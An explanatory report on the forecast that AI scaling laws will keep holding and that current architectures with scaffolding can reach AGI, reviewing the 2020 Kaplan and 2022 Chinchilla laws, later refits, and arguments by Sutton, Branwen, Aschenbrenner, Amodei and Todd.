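# The view that scaling laws will hold and that current AI architectures, with scaffolding, can reach AGI

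## What the view claims and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do almost all cognitive work at least as well as people. A well-known forecast of how developers will build it makes two claims. The first is that language models will keep improving with more computing power and data, following the regular pattern that researchers at the AI company OpenAI described in 2020. The second is that today's kinds of neural network will be enough for AGI once they are larger and have tools, memory and room to reason step by step.

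In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call people who hold this view "scaling maximalists" and say they expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The report's example is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The report estimates that companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. It treats this spending as an implicit forecast about AGI, but cautions that a firm may also spend because it fears a rival will reach AGI first.

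### Two claims, not one

The position, which Sarma and colleagues call "continuation and sufficiency", consists of two claims. The continuation claim is that scaling laws will continue to hold as models and training runs grow. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. The sufficiency claim is that current architectures, scaled up and given scaffolding, can reach AGI. Scaffolding is whatever developers build around a trained model to extend it, such as prompts for stepwise reasoning, document retrieval, tools, memory, and loops in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again.

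Either claim can be true without the other. If the scaling laws hold for another thousandfold increase in computation, models will predict text better than any do now. But they would still fall short of AGI if most work also requires months of learning on the job and neither training nor scaffolding provides that. If the laws instead fail next year and bigger training runs stop producing better models, AGI might still arrive, because existing models could be a good enough base for longer reasoning, better tools and further training on tasks.

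The main opponents divide along the same line. One camp accepts that scaling works but holds that current systems lack an ability, such as continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after deployment), that further scaling will not produce. The other argues that scaling itself is reaching its limits, because data or money is running short or each further increase brings smaller gains.

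Together, the two claims do not give a date for AGI. Someone also has to pay for the larger training runs, and lower error in predicting text has to lead to wider ability. Sarma and colleagues place the disagreement at this second step. They write that both sides expect scores on benchmarks (standard tests) to keep rising, but disagree about whether the gains will carry over to tasks that are really new.

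### Loss, compute and the straight line

A language model is a neural network, made up of simple numerical units connected in layers. The strengths of the connections are the model's parameters, and training adjusts them. Most leading models use a design called the transformer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the transformer's distinctive part is an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most for each output.

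Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary. If it assigned probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, which is about 0.7 when p is 1/2 and about 4.6 when p is 1/100. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

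Pretraining loss is the model's average loss over text it has not seen, which some papers report as log-perplexity. A loss of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens, since e² is roughly 7.4. No model can reduce the loss to zero, because some text can't be predicted with certainty, such as the next name in a list of wedding guests. The irreducible loss is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have.

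Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), that go into training a model. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate it at six FLOP per parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and the other four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so a single pass over their full dataset of 23 billion tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Researchers compare such quantities by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

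Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a power law in model size, in data and in compute, so long as the other two are not the bottleneck. In a power law, the loss L is proportional to X^(−α), where X is the quantity that grows and α is a fixed exponent. Taking logarithms gives log L = constant − α log X, which is a straight line of slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. Each time X is multiplied by a given factor, the loss therefore falls by the same percentage. In their data, doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, increasing it tenfold cuts the loss by about 16%, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

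Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the scaling curve at the largest sizes they trained, but they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. So the claim that the trend will continue is best read as covering only the scales that developers can afford to reach.

Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet very useful. Further stages turn it into a product. The most important stage here is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a mathematics problem, the model writes a chain of thought (intermediate steps before the answer), a program checks the answer, and the procedure reinforces attempts with correct answers. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, but test-time compute, the computation used to run the model, can still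 vary. For example, the model can write a longer chain of thought, or make a hundred attempts at one problem and choose an answer by vote.

### What counts as a current architecture

The strength of the sufficiency claim depends on what "current architectures" includes. On the narrowest reading, the claim is that pretraining alone will produce general ability if a transformer is given more parameters, data and compute. Researchers at DeepMind wrote something close to this in 2022, when they said they expected a broadly capable and adaptable agent to come from "scaling data, compute and parameters". *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of AI agents as the route to AGI, quotes the passage.

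A broader reading of the view includes the full 2026 approach of pretraining, RL and test-time compute, with scaffolding around the resulting model. Benjamin Todd describes this approach in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he updated in October 2026. He attributes recent progress to larger base models, RL that teaches them to reason, longer thinking, and better scaffolding for agents. He says RL now uses most training compute, up from a tiny fraction in 2024.

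The widest reading covers the same family of networks with gradual changes. One such change is a mixture of experts, in which the network contains many sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each token, so the parameter count can grow faster than the compute per token. Another is a longer context, which lets the model take in more text at once. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, tries to draw the outer boundary. It counts topics that large research communities already pursue with frontier models, including working memory and continual learning, as "evolutions" of the paradigm. A "paradigm shift" would be more dramatic, such as a completely novel architecture or optimisation procedure.

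Most proponents today argue that pretraining combined with other methods can reach AGI, and few still argue that pretraining alone is enough. They also allow for gradual changes. Sarma and colleagues, for example, include tool use, retrieval and chain of thought in the position, with "incremental architectural improvements along the way".

The claim that current architectures are sufficient for AGI depends heavily on the allowance for gradual changes. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe, including its frozen parameters, is insufficient for human-level AGI, and they think some of the gradual changes will be necessary. They cite no survey for the consensus. If they are right, the sufficiency claim is false of the recipe as it stands but may still be true of the wider family that includes those changes.

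The claim can't be proven wrong if people label every invention that works an "evolution" after the fact. Continual learning is hard to classify because Genewein and colleagues call it an evolution, while 80,000 Hours lists among the objections to AGI by 2030 that it may need a bigger breakthrough. A fair test would specify in advance which kinds of solution count as evolutions.

The whole-recipe reading also stretches the continuation claim. The laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, and that Hoffmann and colleagues revised in 2022, describe pretraining loss, so the claim needs separate regularities for RL and test-time compute. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, the interviewer told Amodei that RL had no publicly known scaling law and asked what the scaling hypothesis now was. Amodei replied that he had held the same hypothesis since 2017 and that it had never been about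 language models in particular. His answer is consistent, but it makes the hypothesis much broader than the published pretraining curves can confirm.

### The law, the growth and the payoff

People who say that scaling is slowing down may mean quite different things, and the philosopher Toby Ord has separated three of them:

- the law itself, that is, the relation between loss and model size, data or compute;
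- the yearly growth in the compute that developers spend on pretraining a leading model;
- the practical worth of each tenfold increase in that compute.

A scaling law can hold exactly even if companies stop paying for larger training runs, or if the next reduction in loss does little for users.

Ord treats the three separately. He thinks the law may well hold without a break, but he estimates that the annual increase in pretraining compute has dropped from more than tenfold to less than threefold. He also believes that each tenfold increase now yields a smaller gain, possibly because developers have already used all the books and have only poorer text to add. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord writes that the most important trend in modern AI has come to an end. He means the growth of training compute, so the continuation claim could still be true.

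Todd agrees that the growth of pretraining has slowed, but attributes this to the arrival of more effective uses for the compute. He cites Anthropic's model Mythos as a counterexample to the claim that larger pretraining runs no longer bring gains. Mythos came out well ahead of trend on a composite of benchmarks, and the leading explanation is a significantly larger pretraining run. One model is not enough to establish how much a tenfold increase in pretraining helps, but it makes it harder to argue that the gains have ended.

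Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, is another source of confusion. 80,000 Hours estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, for a combined twelvefold. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains in hardware (1.5), investment (2.5) and algorithms (3), get a little over eleven and round down to ten. Ord excludes algorithmic gains from what he calls scaling because he says they come from adding researchers rather than chips. One writer can therefore report tenfold yearly growth and another less than threefold without either miscounting.

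### Which AGI

Whether current architectures are sufficient for AGI depends on how demanding the definition of AGI is. Genewein and colleagues require an AI to match the median human on most cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues require it to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Bengio and colleagues require it to do all or almost all cognitive tasks. Their definition is close to the one used in this report and is among the more demanding, although it excludes manual labour.

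*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires AGI to have the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests of human intelligence to score models in ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%, with long-term memory storage a particularly serious gap.

An AI agent might learn nothing lasting from its work but keep thorough notes and look them up. Under a definition of AGI based on tasks, the agent succeeds if its notes are good enough for it to do the job. On the test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, it would presumably lose marks for memory however good its output. Whether scaffolding can make up for a missing ability therefore depends partly on the definition of AGI.

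Under loose definitions of AGI, the sufficiency claim becomes almost trivial. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, in another passage quoted in *Position*, wrote in 2023 that the language models of the day had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has speculated that some commercial models have reached a kind of AGI. She pointed to Claude's coding, which she compared with that of the company's top engineers. More evidence about what models do will not resolve disagreements over whether they count as AGI. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that people largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence.

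Forecast dates also depend on the definition. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, which explains some of the 69-year gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how the survey framed the question.

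## What the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 say

Before today's large language models existed, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the technology company Baidu measured regular scaling in neural networks. In their 2017 paper, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, they studied how error falls as training data grows in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They took samples from each training set, roughly doubling the size each time, and searched for the model that did best at each size. Then they recorded its error on data it had not seen. The experiments took about 50 years of computing time on graphics processors.

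In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, but the measured exponents were between −0.07 and −0.35, so reducing error took far more data than the theory implied. In translation, the exponent was about −0.128, so halving the error takes more than 200 times as much data. An exponent of −0.5 would require only four times as much.

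Better architectures lowered the curve but did not make it steeper. Lowering a whole power-law curve by a constant factor has the same effect as multiplying the data by a constant factor, so in these experiments a better design was equivalent to a one-off gain in data and did not speed up later progress. Hestness and colleagues also expected every curve to flatten eventually, as the error approached its irreducible part. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) notes that this work established that a power law in data exists but gave no practical way to predict the error of a particular model.

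### The three laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues filled much of that gap for language models. They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They also varied the depth and width of the networks, the number of attention heads, and the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes before adjusting its parameters.

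The loss depended strongly on scale and only weakly on shape. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a network with 48 narrower ones. But the type of network did matter. LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but did worse on later ones.

The paper's main result is a set of three power laws, one for each quantity that can hold a model back.

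| What limits the model | Exponent | Range covered | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 0.076 | six orders of magnitude | loss falls by 16% |
| Training tokens (D) | 0.095 | over two orders of magnitude | loss falls by 20% |
| Training compute (C) | 0.050 | eight orders of magnitude | loss falls by 11% |

The compute law assumes that the developer picks the best model size for each compute budget. Training compute is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer who doubles the parameters on a fixed budget must halve the tokens. The compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens is the one that gives the lowest loss for that budget.

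Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most new compute should go into bigger models. In their fit, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, where C is compute, so ten times the compute calls for a model about five times as large and only about twice as much text. They also advised developers to stop training well before the loss levels off.

This advice is consistent with the exponents, although, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it seems at first to contradict them because loss falls faster with data than with parameters. The data law describes a model that trains on a limited text until it stops improving, whereas a developer with plenty of text and a fixed budget is limited by training steps. Kaplan and colleagues found that the part of the loss due to too few steps shrinks with an exponent of 0.76, ten times the exponent for model size. A little extra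 training therefore removes most of that part, and the rest of the budget reduces loss more when used for parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. If data grows as slowly as they advised, the data law allows the loss to fall only as about C^(−0.03), while the compute law predicts that it will fall as C^(−0.05). The two predictions meet at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though these estimates could be off by a factor of ten either way. They expected the laws to break down at or before this point, which they described as many orders of magnitude away, and conjectured that the loss there, about 1.7, might be close to the irreducible loss of the text. By 2021, DeepMind had used 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train a single model, Gopher.

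### The correction of 2022

Other developers had by then followed the advice to grow models faster than data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, yet each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked whether this was the best use of the compute. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways:

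- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each, and found which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. For every budget the loss formed a valley when plotted against model size, and they fitted a parabola to locate the bottom.
- They fitted one formula for the loss to all the runs together.

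The best model size grew as C^0.50 by the fixed-size method, C^0.49 by the fixed-budget method and C^0.46 by the formula. All three exponents are well below the 0.73 of 2020. They imply that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, so a model twice as large needs about twice as much text. The fixed-budget method gave similar exponents on two other datasets, web text (0.50) and computer code (0.53).

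The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, since even a perfectly trained network of that size would fall short of an ideal predictor. B/D^β is the penalty for limited training. The laws of 2020 had no term like E, and their curves head towards zero if anyone extends them far enough.

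The well-known rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter comes from these estimates. A model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20 billion tokens according to the fixed-size method, a 67-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens, and a trillion-parameter model on 21 trillion. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, and Gopher on barely more than 1.

The rule minimises loss for a given training budget and leaves out the later cost of running the model. A company that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which costs more to train to the same loss but less to run. A high ratio in a commercial model is therefore not evidence against the law.

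Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula twice. For 10²¹ FLOP of compute, the 2020 formula gave an optimal model size of 4.7 billion parameters, and theirs gave 2.9 billion. They trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. Then they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data.

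Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse in only four subjects. It averaged 65.1% on 62 varied tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, against Gopher's 54.4%. It also needed less computation to run because it was smaller.

The comparison is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the split. Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different tokeniser and a different mix of text. Its training data was four times larger and therefore more likely to include some of the test text, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench than on the text-prediction results. They had only two comparable runs at large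 scale. Some curvature in their data also suggested that the best models at very large budgets might be even smaller than they had estimated.

### Why the two papers disagreed

Exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 lead to very different model sizes. Extended to Gopher's computing budget, the 2020 formula gives an optimal size of roughly 800 billion parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues put it between 40 and 70 billion. They attributed the difference to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which developers usually lower as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, so short runs ended before the learning rate had come down. Two later papers found that this was not the main cause of the difference.

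Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to how the two teams counted parameters. A language model contains a table, called the embedding, that turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of their count because the trends looked cleaner without it. The table makes up about half of a model whose other parameters total 10 million, but a negligible share of a large model. As models grow, the count without the table therefore rises proportionally faster than the true total, which makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it really does.

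To check this, Pearce and Song used the 2022 formula to generate artificial training curves for the model sizes used in 2020, then analysed them without counting the embedding parameters. They got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent for these models was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding parameters.

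*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the 2020 experiment with more than 900 training runs and corrected it one step at a time. It started from the raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting it to 0.73 to allow for an inefficient batch size. The table gives the exponent after each change, on two datasets of web text.

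| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 experiment | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of the run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and like the embedding it takes up a large share of a small model. In the 2020 set-up, the warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted so long that small models needed extra text to get through it, which made them look inefficient. Hoffmann and colleagues had thought it essential to match the learning-rate decay to the length of the run, but doing so moved the exponent by only 0.03. The final experiment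 used no decay and still matched their result.

The two explanations overlap, and both support the 2022 allocation. The error was easy to make because a scaling law extrapolates from small models to large ones, and each of the faults that Porian and colleagues identified matters most in small models. A modest bias in the small-model results became a more than tenfold error in the recommended size of a model like Gopher.

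### What a hundredfold increase in compute buys

The 2022 formula predicts how far loss will fall as scale increases. For Chinchilla, N is 7 × 10¹⁰ and D is 1.4 × 10¹². The parameter penalty is 406.4 divided by N^0.34, or about 0.083. The data penalty is 410.7 divided by D^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding the irreducible 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.937. The table repeats the calculation for Gopher and for two larger models, one with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data and one with a hundred times. Entries may not add up exactly because of rounding.

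| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's N and D | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
| A hundred times Chinchilla's N and D | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.752 |

Training a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters on ten times the data takes a hundred times the compute. This halves the reducible part of the loss, which is everything above 1.69, from 0.247 to 0.124, but lowers the total loss by only 6%. Chinchilla's average uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among 6.9 equally likely tokens. The larger model lowers that number to 6.1, and a perfect predictor would reach 5.4.

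The next hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible part again, to 0.062. In absolute terms, this step removes half as much loss as the first for a hundred times the compute, so each unit of loss removed takes about 200 times as much compute. Diminishing returns are part of the law, so a larger run that improves the loss by less than the previous one did doesn't by itself show that scaling has failed.

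The formula also shows why both parameters and data have to grow. If Chinchilla had unlimited parameters but still only 1.4 trillion tokens, its loss would fall no lower than 1.853, a smaller improvement than ten times the parameters and ten times the data would bring. Gopher was also limited mainly by data, with a data penalty almost five times its parameter penalty.

A reduction of 0.12 in loss does not measure how much a user benefits. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the irreducible loss may be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in this distance could greatly improve quality. On that view, halving the distance matters more than one would expect from a 6% reduction in loss.

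### A corrected fit

Chinchilla's own figures show a flaw in the published constants. At the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, moving a little from one to the other should leave the loss unchanged. For this formula, that happens when α times the parameter penalty equals β times the data penalty. For Chinchilla, the two products are 0.028 and 0.046. According to the formula, Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text, even though it was built to be compute-optimal.

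Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. The authors, at the research organisation Epoch AI, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in the paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Then they fitted the same formula again and got

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Besiroglu and colleagues found two faults in the 2022 paper. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. More seriously, the program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stopping also explained the paper's narrow margins of error, which Besiroglu and colleagues estimated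 would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The refit strengthens the practical advice. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The new constants imply about 20. They also make the two products for Chinchilla almost equal, at about 0.028 each.

The new constants leave less room for loss to fall. They predict a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla and 1.886 with a hundred times the compute. The reducible part shrinks by 56%, slightly more than before, but there is less of it to remove because the estimated irreducible loss has risen from 1.69 to 1.82. The original constants predicted a loss of 1.814 for the larger model, which the refit implies no model could reach on this text, however large. The two fits use the same formula and much the same experiments, but they disagree on how to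 allocate compute and how low loss can go.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly kept the power-law form and the idea of increasing parameters and data together, but has cast more doubt on the exact formula and how far it extrapolates.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper don't match the architectures it describes, with discrepancies as large as 15.2% for some models. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. They then distorted the counts on purpose. Adding random noise or multiplying every count by the same factor left the ratio roughly constant across compute budgets, but adding a fixed number of parameters to every model, the same kind of error as the miscounted embedding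 parameters of 2020, made the ratio drift with compute.

In that last test, the estimated irreducible loss, E, ranged from 1.57 to 1.90. The distortions were extreme, and the largest added or removed almost as many parameters as the smallest model had. Still, the range is wider than the reducible part of Chinchilla's loss, so the estimate of E is less reliable than the 20-to-1 rule.

A more basic criticism comes from researchers at Meta. In the 2022 formula, a given amount of extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large sets of training runs and found that it is false. Parameters and data reinforce each other, so a larger model gains more from extra text. They propose the formula

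L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

which is identical to the 2022 version when k is 1. The original is accurate when parameters and data are in balance, but it errs by several percent when a model has far too much of one for the other.

They also fitted both formulas to small runs and used them to predict larger ones. On Meta's own runs, the average error for the largest models fell from 5.2% with the old formula to 0.7% with the new one, though that group had only three models. On the other dataset, it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. A 5% error matters because 5% of Chinchilla's loss is about 0.10, which is most of the reduction the original formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

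Videau and colleagues report that the two formulas also disagree more and more about the best ratio of tokens to parameters as compute grows, and differ a hundredfold at the compute that leading developers now use. This doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who reanalysed the 2022 experiments and did not train larger models. The ratio of 20 to 1 describes those experiments well but may not hold for much larger budgets. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on the difficulty of estimating scaling laws, also cites work by Czech and colleagues from the same year on systematic biases in the parabolas of the fixed-budget method.

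The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the training data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who found that the ratio should be lower for higher-quality data. A developer who changes the data therefore has to measure the scaling law again.

### What the laws leave out

Strictly, the laws predict the average loss on text like the training text. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI research originally aimed for intelligent behaviour, which is not the same as accurate prediction on a test set. Some evidence suggests that the regularity extends to other kinds of text. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and general web pages. The loss was somewhat higher there, but it fell in step with the loss on the training distribution as the models grew.

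Loss values can't be compared directly between studies. Loss per token depends on how the software splits text into tokens, so a loss of 1.9 in one paper may be better or worse than 1.9 in another. For the same reason, the constants in the formulas have no deeper meaning. Kaplan and colleagues gave 1.7 for their crossing point, but its similarity to the 1.69 from 2022 is no reason to connect the two.

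The laws also describe a pattern that has no accepted explanation. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is still unclear why cross-entropy loss follows a power law. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that without a theory it is hard to know when to trust the laws. Their own advice on model size, which was revised within two years, is an example.

The formulas don't predict the loss at which a model can write a working program or spot a flaw in a contract. Porian and colleagues list this as a limitation of the whole line of research, including their own paper. For example, the 2022 formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 3% below Gopher's, and nobody could have worked out from that figure that Chinchilla would score almost eight points higher on MMLU. Usefulness is even harder to predict from loss, since it also depends on price, reliability and the later stages of training.

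The laws also do not include time as a variable, so anyone forecasting the loss of the best model in 2030 must first forecast how much compute developers will buy and how much suitable text they will find by then. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 200 trillion tokens, more than 140 times what Chinchilla trained on.

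## The case that the laws will continue to hold

The formulas of 2020 and 2022 describe past training runs. Using them to forecast means assuming that larger runs will fall on the same curves. The main evidence cited by people who assume this is that the curves have continued when informed observers expected them to bend. They also argue that several theoretical explanations of the power law give no reason for it to fail at the scales developers can now afford.

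### From the bitter lesson to the big blob of compute

The argument began with other kinds of AI, before language models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, not on an expert's understanding of the game. Some 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. Sutton describes a similar pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. He names search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily".

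Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" compares kinds of methods and contains no scaling law. It gives a good reason to prefer learning over hand-written rules, but it does not single out transformers or next-token prediction, and Sutton doubts that language models are the route to AGI. His examples are all successes, and a fairer test would include general methods that used a lot of computation and failed.

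Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) applied the idea to GPT-3. Its "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak version, which Branwen attributes to the DeepMind of the time, researchers still have to find the right algorithms one by one, and each then benefits from scale.

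Branwen had thought that the scaling curves were starting to bend, and that by 100 billion parameters further scaling might be hard to justify. GPT-3 was well past that size, and its loss still followed the trend. He also argues that a lower loss should bring intelligence, which he calls the pretraining thesis. He measures loss in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. A model first learns how common each letter is, which cuts the loss from 8 bits to about 5. Learning spelling, word associations and simple grammar cuts it to about 2. The remaining errors are rarer and harder to remove. Matching "he" and "she" to the right character saves less than 0.02 bits, though any reader would notice the mistake. A model needs some grasp of cause and effect to avoid writing that ice cream melts in a freezer. If people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, a model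 that matched them would have had to learn whatever people use to do it.

Branwen says he never found this argument convincing by itself. He thought there might be too little text to teach logical reasoning, models might spend their extra capacity on surface detail, or the architecture might be unable to learn abstraction at any size. GPT-3's results changed his mind, so his case, too, rests more on the empirical record than on the argument.

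In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts AI progress by extrapolating growth in effective compute. He estimates that larger training runs and better algorithms each add about half an order of magnitude a year. He counts separately the gains from "unhobbling" models with additions such as chain of thought, tools and scaffolding. GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw compute as GPT-2, and he estimates that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 10 to 100. He expected effective compute to grow another 100,000-fold by the end of 2027, enough for models to do the work of an AI researcher, and wrote that this forecast "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

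The straight lines on Aschenbrenner's graph show inputs. His scale for outputs, which runs from a preschooler (GPT-2) to a smart high-school student (GPT-4) to a researcher, is an analogy rather than a measurement. He warns that pretraining on scraped text would plateau without new methods, because the text is running out. The date he predicted is still a year away. In October 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that OpenAI described its most powerful internal model as able to do the work of a human intern.

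Dario Amodei's version is broader. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he restated the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis that he wrote down in 2017. It holds that clever new techniques matter little and that seven things matter a lot:

- the amount of raw compute;
- the quantity of data;
- the quality and breadth of the data;
- the length of training;
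- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal in RL;
- normalisation and conditioning, which he counts as two factors and which keep the numbers inside the network stable.

Amodei says the pretraining scaling laws have continued to hold and still bring gains. When he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he gave the idea about a 50% chance. He now gives 90% to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributes the remaining doubt partly to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan, and partly to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel.

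Compute is only one of the seven factors, so if a very large run has disappointing results, a supporter can blame narrow data or unstable training. Almost no single failure would refute the hypothesis, which makes it more useful as a checklist for engineers than as a prediction about the next run.

In the 80,000 Hours article, Benjamin Todd extends the argument beyond the original scaling laws. His four drivers of progress are larger base models, RL, longer thinking and better scaffolding. He argues that a new driver has appeared each time an old one seemed about to run out, as when reasoning models took over after pretraining appeared to slow in 2024. He expects new drivers to keep coming while compute and research talent keep growing, because researchers look for other approaches when they notice diminishing returns. He says a new driver has arrived every year or two, and a more fundamental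 advance, such as the transformer, about every ten years.

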